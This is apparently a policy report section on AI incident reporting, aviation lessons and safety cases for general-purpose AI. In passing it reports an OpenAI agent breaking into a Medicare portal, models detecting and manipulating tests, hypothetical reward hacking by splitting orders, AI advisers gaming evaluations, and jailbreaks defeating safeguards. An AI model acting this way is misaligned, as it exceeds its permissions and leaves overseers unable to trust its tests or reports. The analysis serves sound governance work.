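Lawyers and trainers also disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face had to be reported. This case is simpler because Hugging Face has many users in the EU. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required OpenAI to file its report. In November, the Commission questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

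SB 53 was in force and covers models that a company uses only internally. However, nobody was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and OpenAI's account does not describe the model deceiving the company. If the incident had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 27 August.

China's guide is for companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China, which OpenAI does not do. China's cybersecurity rules would have required the operator of a hacked portal to report the breach within hours, but only if the breach was serious enough and the operator had noticed it.

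Even where a reporting duty applied, the developer would have reported to EU or California authorities. Neither Article 55 of the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a developer whose agent breaks into a system to warn that system's owner. This omission is surprising because the owner is the one who can fix the vulnerability.

Australia plans to change its own law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the proposed AI safety regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but the one on reporting only asks it to "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the recommendations set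 no reporting rule or start date.

### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

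The United States responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics use it to report mistakes and near misses in confidence. NASA runs the system because, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, it cannot suspend anyone's licence. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for a pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, unless the case involves a crime or an accident.

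The EU also has a confidential reporting system, and it makes some reports compulsory. Airlines and manufacturers must report events that could pose a significant safety risk, even if no one was hurt, within 72 hours of learning of them.

After an accident, a separate body such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates to find the causes, not to assign blame. The manufacturer contributes experts and data but does not write the conclusions. Investigators publish their final report, but their recommendations are not binding. The regulator, however, can issue an *airworthiness directive*, and an aircraft that does not comply with it is not allowed to fly.

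| Element | Aviation | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of near misses | Yes | No | Only some deception by models |
| Confidential channel for individuals | Yes, including for their own mistakes | Protection for whistleblowers | Protection for whistleblowers and an anonymous channel inside large companies |
| Independent investigation | Yes | No, the provider investigates | No |
| Published findings | Yes | No general duty | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
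| Mandatory fixes | Yes | Yes, authorities can order corrections or a recall | No |

The largest gap is probably the lack of an independent investigator. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the company that built the system investigates why it failed, and the authority must rely mostly on what the company provides. The NTSB independently investigates some car crashes, but Cruise hired the firm that investigated its San Francisco crash. General-purpose models have no equivalent of the NTSB.

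The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis has proposed bringing aviation's safety principles into the AI Act. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on disasters in several industries and recommend that AI organisations examine themselves critically after near misses as well as accidents. They also recommend senior staff whose job is safety, and incentives for people who insist on looking for problems. One of their examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Its operators and regulators were so confident in the design that they repeatedly discounted the incidents, which would have limited the value of a duty to report them.

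Kroll and colleagues also describe failures in aviation. Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed safety work on a new subsystem in the 737 MAX and did not tell pilots about important differences from an earlier version. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA issued a directive on how crews should respond to a fault. Although aviation had every element in the table, the 737 MAX kept flying, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first.

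An investigating body for AI would also need qualified staff. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked the government to set skill requirements for people who investigate serious AI incidents. The concern is fair because the people who know most about how large models fail tend to work for the companies that build them.

### Arguments against broad reporting duties

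Companies worry that a report can become evidence against them, so their lawyers have good reason to keep it short. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports to the US car safety regulator left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Aviation reduces this fear by waiving penalties for honest mistakes and keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, while the underlying facts remain available to victims.

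Australia may find it hard to combine these approaches. Its review suggests both mandatory reporting and a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. A company that reports an incident would then give prosecutors evidence against itself. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by counting a prompt and complete report in the company's favour, while still punishing companies that hide incidents.

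A small regulator could also overlook important reports if it receives too many. If one in a million agent runs contains a near miss, a billion runs produce 1,000 reports, and OpenAI's review covered several billion runs. But the number of reports depends on the threshold for reporting. A regulator could require an individual report whenever an agent gets into someone else's system, but only a monthly count of the attempts that safeguards blocked. EU medical device rules already let manufacturers combine similar incidents with a known cause into periodic summaries. The American aviation system also handles around 100,000 reports a year, so volume alone doesn't seem to be a decisive objection.

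Reports can also reveal trade secrets or unfixed vulnerabilities. This is a good reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the owner of the affected system, who needs the details to fix it. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

Keeping reports secret permanently would prevent other developers from learning from them, as happened with the airlines in 1974. NASA removes names from reports, which works because thousands of pilots could have written any one of them. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and most readers could guess whose agent broke into a health agency's server. Protection for these companies will have to come mainly from limits on how authorities and courts can use a report.

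## Safety cases, and whether safety engineering carries over to general-purpose AI

In a *safety case*, a company argues, with evidence, that its system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Offshore, railway and nuclear regulators often require one before a company may operate. Some AI developers now write similar documents about general-purpose models, although these models have no particular use or environment.

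### Claim, argument and evidence

A grocery company's robots deliver along the pavements of a town. Before a robot crosses a road, a remote operator checks the traffic through its cameras and approves the crossing. If the radio link fails halfway across, the robot's fallback is to pause for up to 1 second while it tries to reconnect, and then to drive on to the far kerb by itself. With invented figures, the company's safety case for this fallback might include:

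- *Claim:* A robot that loses its link on a road reaches the far kerb before the next car arrives.
- *Argument:* Operators approve a crossing only when the nearest car is at least 10 seconds away. The widest road on the robots' routes is 9 metres, which takes 6 seconds at 1.5 metres per second. With the pause, a robot needs at most 7 seconds.
- *Evidence:* The company has a survey of every crossing, records of the operators' approvals, and results from 300 trials in which testers cut the link at random moments and the robot always reached the kerb in time.

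A reviewer can now raise specific objections. The argument doesn't cover vans parked across the lowered kerb, which would leave the robot standing in the road. The trials only support a failure rate below about 1%. If the company later adds a route with a 15-metre road, the crossing takes 10 + 1 = 11 seconds and the claim becomes false, even though nobody has changed the robot.

A safety case for a whole vehicle can contain hundreds of claims, so engineers often draw it as a diagram. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) explains Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used method developed at the University of York in the 1990s. The main claim is at the top, and lines lead down through smaller claims to the evidence. Even a complete diagram only gives reasons to believe the main claim, which new evidence can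 overturn.

A manufacturer can also build its safety case from its suppliers' safety cases. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of a component that detects workers with an infrared camera, which works only if their body heat is visible through their clothes. The supplier has to state this assumption, and someone further along the supply chain has to ensure that it holds, for example by restricting what workers may wear.

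### Goals and checklists

With a checklist, a regulator or standards body decides what a safe product needs, and the company shows that its product has everything on the list. In a goal-based system, the regulator sets the aim and the company has to argue that it has met that aim.

The tables in IEC 61508, which match development techniques to safety integrity levels, are a demanding kind of checklist. According to Adler and Klaes, such tables rest on an unwritten argument that software developed with these techniques will be safe enough. The experts behind them had simple safety functions in mind, such as a light barrier that shuts down a machine. A robot that steers around people has to predict where they will walk, and an auditor who checks every row for such a robot might not notice that the original reasoning no longer applies. In a safety case, the developer has to write the reasoning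 down. Adler and Klaes discussed their proposal with safety experts at a workshop but did not test whether it leads to fewer accidents.

Britain's offshore industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that detailed rules alone could not have prevented such a disaster. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, defends this conclusion against the engineer Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases. He argues that rule-makers could never have kept up with the technology, and that the new system made operators take more responsibility for their risks. However, Britain added safety cases to its other regulatory tools, so operators still had rules to follow.

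UL 4600 applies the same approach to driverless vehicles. It covers the quality of the manufacturer's safety argument. The first edition, published in April 2020, had 281 pages but prescribed neither a technology nor a test, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. "We're not standardizing the product," said Philip Koopman, the self-driving expert who helped write it. Under the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), manufacturers have to assume that nobody supervises the driving, so they cannot use an attentive driver as the fallback. That edition also covers driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

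Much of UL 4600 consists of hazards and pitfalls, called prompts. A manufacturer has to address each one or explain why it need not. This is a sensible use of a checklist, because a safety case can be logical and still leave something out. For example, a prompt about blocked kerbs would have helped the grocery company.

Checklists are also much easier to enforce. An inspector can see in a minute whether a robot has a stop button, but needs time and engineering knowledge to notice that a safety argument leaves out parked vans. Goal-based regulation therefore works only if the regulator can afford staff who can challenge the companies' engineers.

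### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Leaking fuel had touched a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no fire-suppression system. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had completed a safety case the year before and concluded that the Nimrod was safe.

The inquiry published its report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years, cost over £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". Most people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

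Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, describes how this happened in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The military had outsourced the work, and none of the crews or engineers at the aircraft's home base took part in it. Very few of them even knew the safety case existed. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or without proper protection, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

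Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but much of it came from younger aircraft on less demanding missions. The maintenance records also contained reasons to worry, and people had come to regard the fuel leaks that occurred in the 1970s and 1980s as normal.

This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists it among Leveson's main criticisms, along with writing the case after engineers have finished the design, when changes are expensive. An honest engineer who has to show that the delivery robot is safe might run all 300 trials on dry days because the test team works outdoors then, while one who has to show that it is dangerous would wait for ice. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps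 impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

### Remedies

Despite the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and recommended that the military keep them. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start from the dangers instead of assuming safety. He said they should be short and easy to understand, and that the military should write them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. In the robot example, the remote operators would help write the case, because they probably know which kerbs the vans block every morning.

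The new name may help a little, but the people writing the safety case still work for an organisation that wants approval. A stronger remedy is to have one team write the safety case and another write a risk case against it, and to give both to the regulator. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, think this could have considerable merit for advanced AI because the models' behaviour is so uncertain. The arrangement would work best if the company could not choose, pay or dismiss the opposing team.

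Researchers know little about whether safety cases prevent accidents. Major accidents are rare, and countries usually introduce safety cases together with other reforms, as Britain did after the Piper Alpha disaster, so the effect of safety cases alone is hard to measure. *Safety Cases*, a review of the research, considers how to get better evidence.

### Four premises

Aviation, railways and nuclear power have become much safer over the decades, and many people want the same methods to govern general-purpose AI. Their argument depends on four premises:

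- *Hazards:* Analysts can list the hazards of a defined use.
- *Operating domain:* The developer can limit the conditions in which the system works.
- *Stability:* The system behaves between tests as it did during them.
- *Responsibility:* Somebody is responsible for the whole system.

The grocery company can meet all four reasonably well. A general-purpose model by itself meets few of them, and an agent built on such a model falls in between.

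#### Listing the hazards

An AI system's hazards depend on how it is used. McDermid and colleagues compare a humanoid robot in a care home, where it touches frail people, with the same robot in a factory, where it mainly endangers maintenance staff. They call safety work on a particular use "downstream" and safety work on the model itself "upstream".

Safety engineers have tried to analyse components without knowing how they will be used. ISO 26262 allows this for car parts, but McDermid and colleagues report that it is difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a manufacturer could fit to each wheel, to the rear axle and both front wheels, or only at the back. Analysing every arrangement was more complex than analysing one real car. A general-purpose model has far more uses than this motor, so its hazards cannot all be listed.

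Analysts can list hazards for the hospital's medicines agent, such as an empty shelf or the wrong strength of vial, but they may miss ways the agent could cause them. McDermid and colleagues suggest that model makers tell deployers about general types of misbehaviour, such as reward hacking, and that each deployer work out how these could appear in its own setting. In the hospital, reward hacking could mean splitting orders to avoid the approval limit. The method is only a proposal, but it seems promising because the hospital could not find these tendencies by itself and the model maker doesn't know about the hospital's approval limit.

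#### Limiting the operating domain

A robotaxi company can keep its cars off icy roads, but even for machines, the limits on operating conditions can be hard to define. Adler and Klaes describe mobile robots in open yards, where engineers may not think of every moving object the robots will meet, such as a cyclist.

An agent's operating domain consists mostly of its permissions. If the medicines agent has passwords for only three suppliers' websites and the bank rejects payments above €5,000, the boundary of its domain may be firmer than that of a car in changeable weather. But an agent that can run its own programs and reach the whole internet has almost no boundary. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal had this problem, and OpenAI later limited the operating domain by restricting network access.

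Developers cannot limit a public chatbot in this way, because people can ask it anything. They rely on filters and on training it to refuse dangerous requests, and users try to get around both. In the 2024 evaluations that McDermid and colleagues reviewed, some methods of doing so worked tens of percent of the time, whereas older industries may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million operations. Newer safeguards may be better, but an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

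#### Stable behaviour between tests

Developers update models, and deployers change the models' instructions and tools. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A safety case for the medicines agent could lapse whenever someone installs a new model or raises the €5,000 limit.

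Older systems change too. The Nimrod aged for decades, and Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases often described old aircraft as they were originally designed. This problem is familiar, but it arises much faster with AI.

A less familiar problem is that a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to do this in emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. Repeating the same tests does not help if the model recognises them each time, so developers also need evidence from ordinary use.

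#### Responsibility for the whole system

The hospital knows its wards but not how the model was trained, and the model maker has never seen those wards. A third company may have built the agent, and its suppliers can change their websites at any time.

McDermid and colleagues propose a modular safety case to connect these parties. The model maker would argue that it has dealt with the model's general dangers, and the deployer would build on that argument to make one for its particular system. Regulators would divide the work similarly. A shipping authority would handle AI that plans voyages, for example, while a national AI regulator would handle direct uses of general models and risks that affect several sectors, such as booking systems for all kinds of transport failing at once.

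This only works if the model maker promises something the deployer can use. Suppose the hospital's argument holds only if the model exceeds its order limit no more than once in a million orders. A model maker is unlikely to guarantee that for a hospital it knows nothing about. The hospital would do better to have the bank enforce the limit, so that its argument no longer depends on the model staying within it.

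The division into maker and deployer also leaves out models that only their developer uses. Brundage and colleagues point out that these can cause harm too, and recommend that auditors examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. The Medicare breach involved no separate deployer. OpenAI was responsible for both the model and its network access, but this clear responsibility did not make up for the lack of limits on the model's operating domain.

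Designers can therefore make the premises roughly true for a product with a narrow purpose and limits enforced outside the model. There is a good case for regulating such products by established methods, but these methods cannot show that a general-purpose model is safe for everything people might do with it.

### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

Some researchers go further and treat AI safety as part of safety engineering. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish this view from the weaker claim that AI developers should learn from safety engineers. They find the stronger view suggested in work by Weidinger and colleagues, who hope that safety engineering's attention to people and organisations can unite researchers who study present-day harms with those who study extreme risks.

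Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the stronger view because it would exclude useful research that doesn't use engineering methods, such as philosophical work on what goals AI should have and proposals to license companies that train very large models. They would count as AI safety research any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy.

They are probably right about the boundaries of the field, but their argument does not show that engineering methods fail on general-purpose AI. A hospital can use hazard analysis whatever researchers call it. Safety engineering also covers more than technical methods, since the Piper Alpha and Nimrod inquiries led to changes in how governments regulate and how organisations make decisions.

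### The limits of the nuclear analogy

Nuclear power is a popular model for AI because a nuclear accident can affect whole countries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. The works on domestic safety regulation are fairly optimistic. Their recommendations include requiring developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below fixed limits, as nuclear operators must, and having a single outside body oversee developers.

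The analogy has clear limits. A reactor stays in one place, its design changes slowly, and it belongs to a licensed operator, so it satisfies most of the four premises. Anyone with the files can copy an AI model, and private companies develop these models quickly. Hatz adds that there is no consensus on the risks of AI comparable to the one on nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson. This is true, but the review included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Researchers who found the analogy useless would mostly not have written such a work, so the sample probably makes the analogy look more helpful than it is.

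AI inside nuclear plants is a better test of safety engineering methods because these plants already have safety engineers, regulators and a limited operating domain. In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) found few attempts at safety cases for AI in such industries, and the two they cite concern hypothetical systems. They expect that traditional safety cases will not easily provide the certainty nuclear regulators need. If they are right, learned behaviour is an obstacle to safety cases even when the AI has a narrow use.

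### Capability thresholds

Developers of general-purpose models have mostly started instead from *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which a developer should take stronger precautions. A typical threshold is the ability to help a person with a basic science education make a known biological weapon.

A hazard analysis starts from a possible harm in a particular use and looks for its causes. A capability threshold applies to a model wherever people use it, and the model can reach it without any fault, accident or identified user. McDermid and colleagues compare the capabilities behind these thresholds to what aviation engineers call "particular risks", such as an engine that bursts and cuts through fuel, power and hydraulic lines at once. Neither method can replace the other, because a model far below every threshold could still order vials at double strength, and a hospital's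 hazard analysis would have no reason to cover biological weapons.

Thresholds also differ from most safety limits because improving a model can bring it closer to them. A model that gets better at biology becomes both more useful and more dangerous, whereas a more reliable brake makes a cart safer.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both have frameworks of this kind. The 2024 versions that McDermid and colleagues describe both covered biological threats, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. Google DeepMind's also covered AI that speeds up AI research, and OpenAI's covered persuasion. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. This suggests the choice of risks still depends heavily on each company's judgement.

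Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds. For each, the company recommends that developers throughout the industry make a "strong argument" for safety:

| Threshold | What a developer should show |
|---|---|
| The model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
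| The model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-funded teams do not become significantly more likely to cause one either |
| People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage | The systems will not commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| The model can automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Even state-backed users and company insiders get no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

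The last threshold applies, among other cases, if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, probably because of AI's own contribution. Gains compound, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic stated in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

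### What happens if the argument fails?

An offshore operator may not run its platform without an accepted safety case. Anthropic originally set itself a similar rule. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still tied each threshold to a fixed set of safeguards.

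Anthropic changed this in a February 2026 rewrite, which separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It will not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it clearly leads the field and cannot make a strong argument for safety. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

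Anthropic may justify going ahead partly because other developers' models are dangerous too, although its board and an independent trust must then approve the decision. This reasoning could be correct about the total risk in the world, but it weakens the argument for safety, and no offshore regulator would accept a safety case that relied on a neighbouring platform being more dangerous.

Anthropic explains its reasoning in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The reports partly follow the remedies proposed after the Nimrod disaster. The company's own experts write them, and the company promises to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk". But the chief executive and another senior employee decide whether the assessment is adequate. The policy requires an outside review if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version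 leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The independent trust can also request a review of any report.

In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR concluded that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's progress, which shows why outside review is useful. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such reviews. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the audited company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

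### Published arguments for a model's safety

McDermid and colleagues summarise four types of argument often used in research on safety cases for advanced AI. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the model reliably behaves as intended, or that a trustworthy AI adviser assesses it as safe.

The simplest safety argument is that a model is unable to cause the harm in question, but this argument stops working as models improve. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold in its policy at the time. However, the company admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a Sabotage Risk Report, which assesses the risk that the model could pursue harmful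 goals of its own. The report is closer to a safety case than a list of test scores is, because the company has to explain why its evidence supports its conclusion.

Asking an AI adviser is probably the weakest option. McDermid and colleagues warn that an adviser trained on the same data as the model may share its limitations, so both could fail for the same reason (a common-cause failure). An adviser could also learn to manipulate its own evaluation.

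### The EU code of practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, applies to the most capable models and combines thresholds with steps from hazard analysis. Companies that sign it must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code, so it must assess manipulation for the EU even though it removed persuasion from its own framework.

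For each risk, the developer describes scenarios in which harm could occur, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The draft European standard for high-risk systems follows a similar sequence. In both, the developer chooses its own criteria, but here they must include measurable levels of capability and a safety margin.

Before releasing a model, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. The same requirement would have improved the grocery company's safety case, because whoever planned the new route would have seen that the case covered only roads up to 9 metres wide.

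The code also generally requires independent outside evaluators, but a developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. Because so few evaluators are qualified, the second exception could matter a great deal. The AI Office can request more information, and the Commission can fine developers that break the underlying law. Unlike an offshore operator, however, a developer does not need a regulator to accept its safety argument before putting the model on sale.
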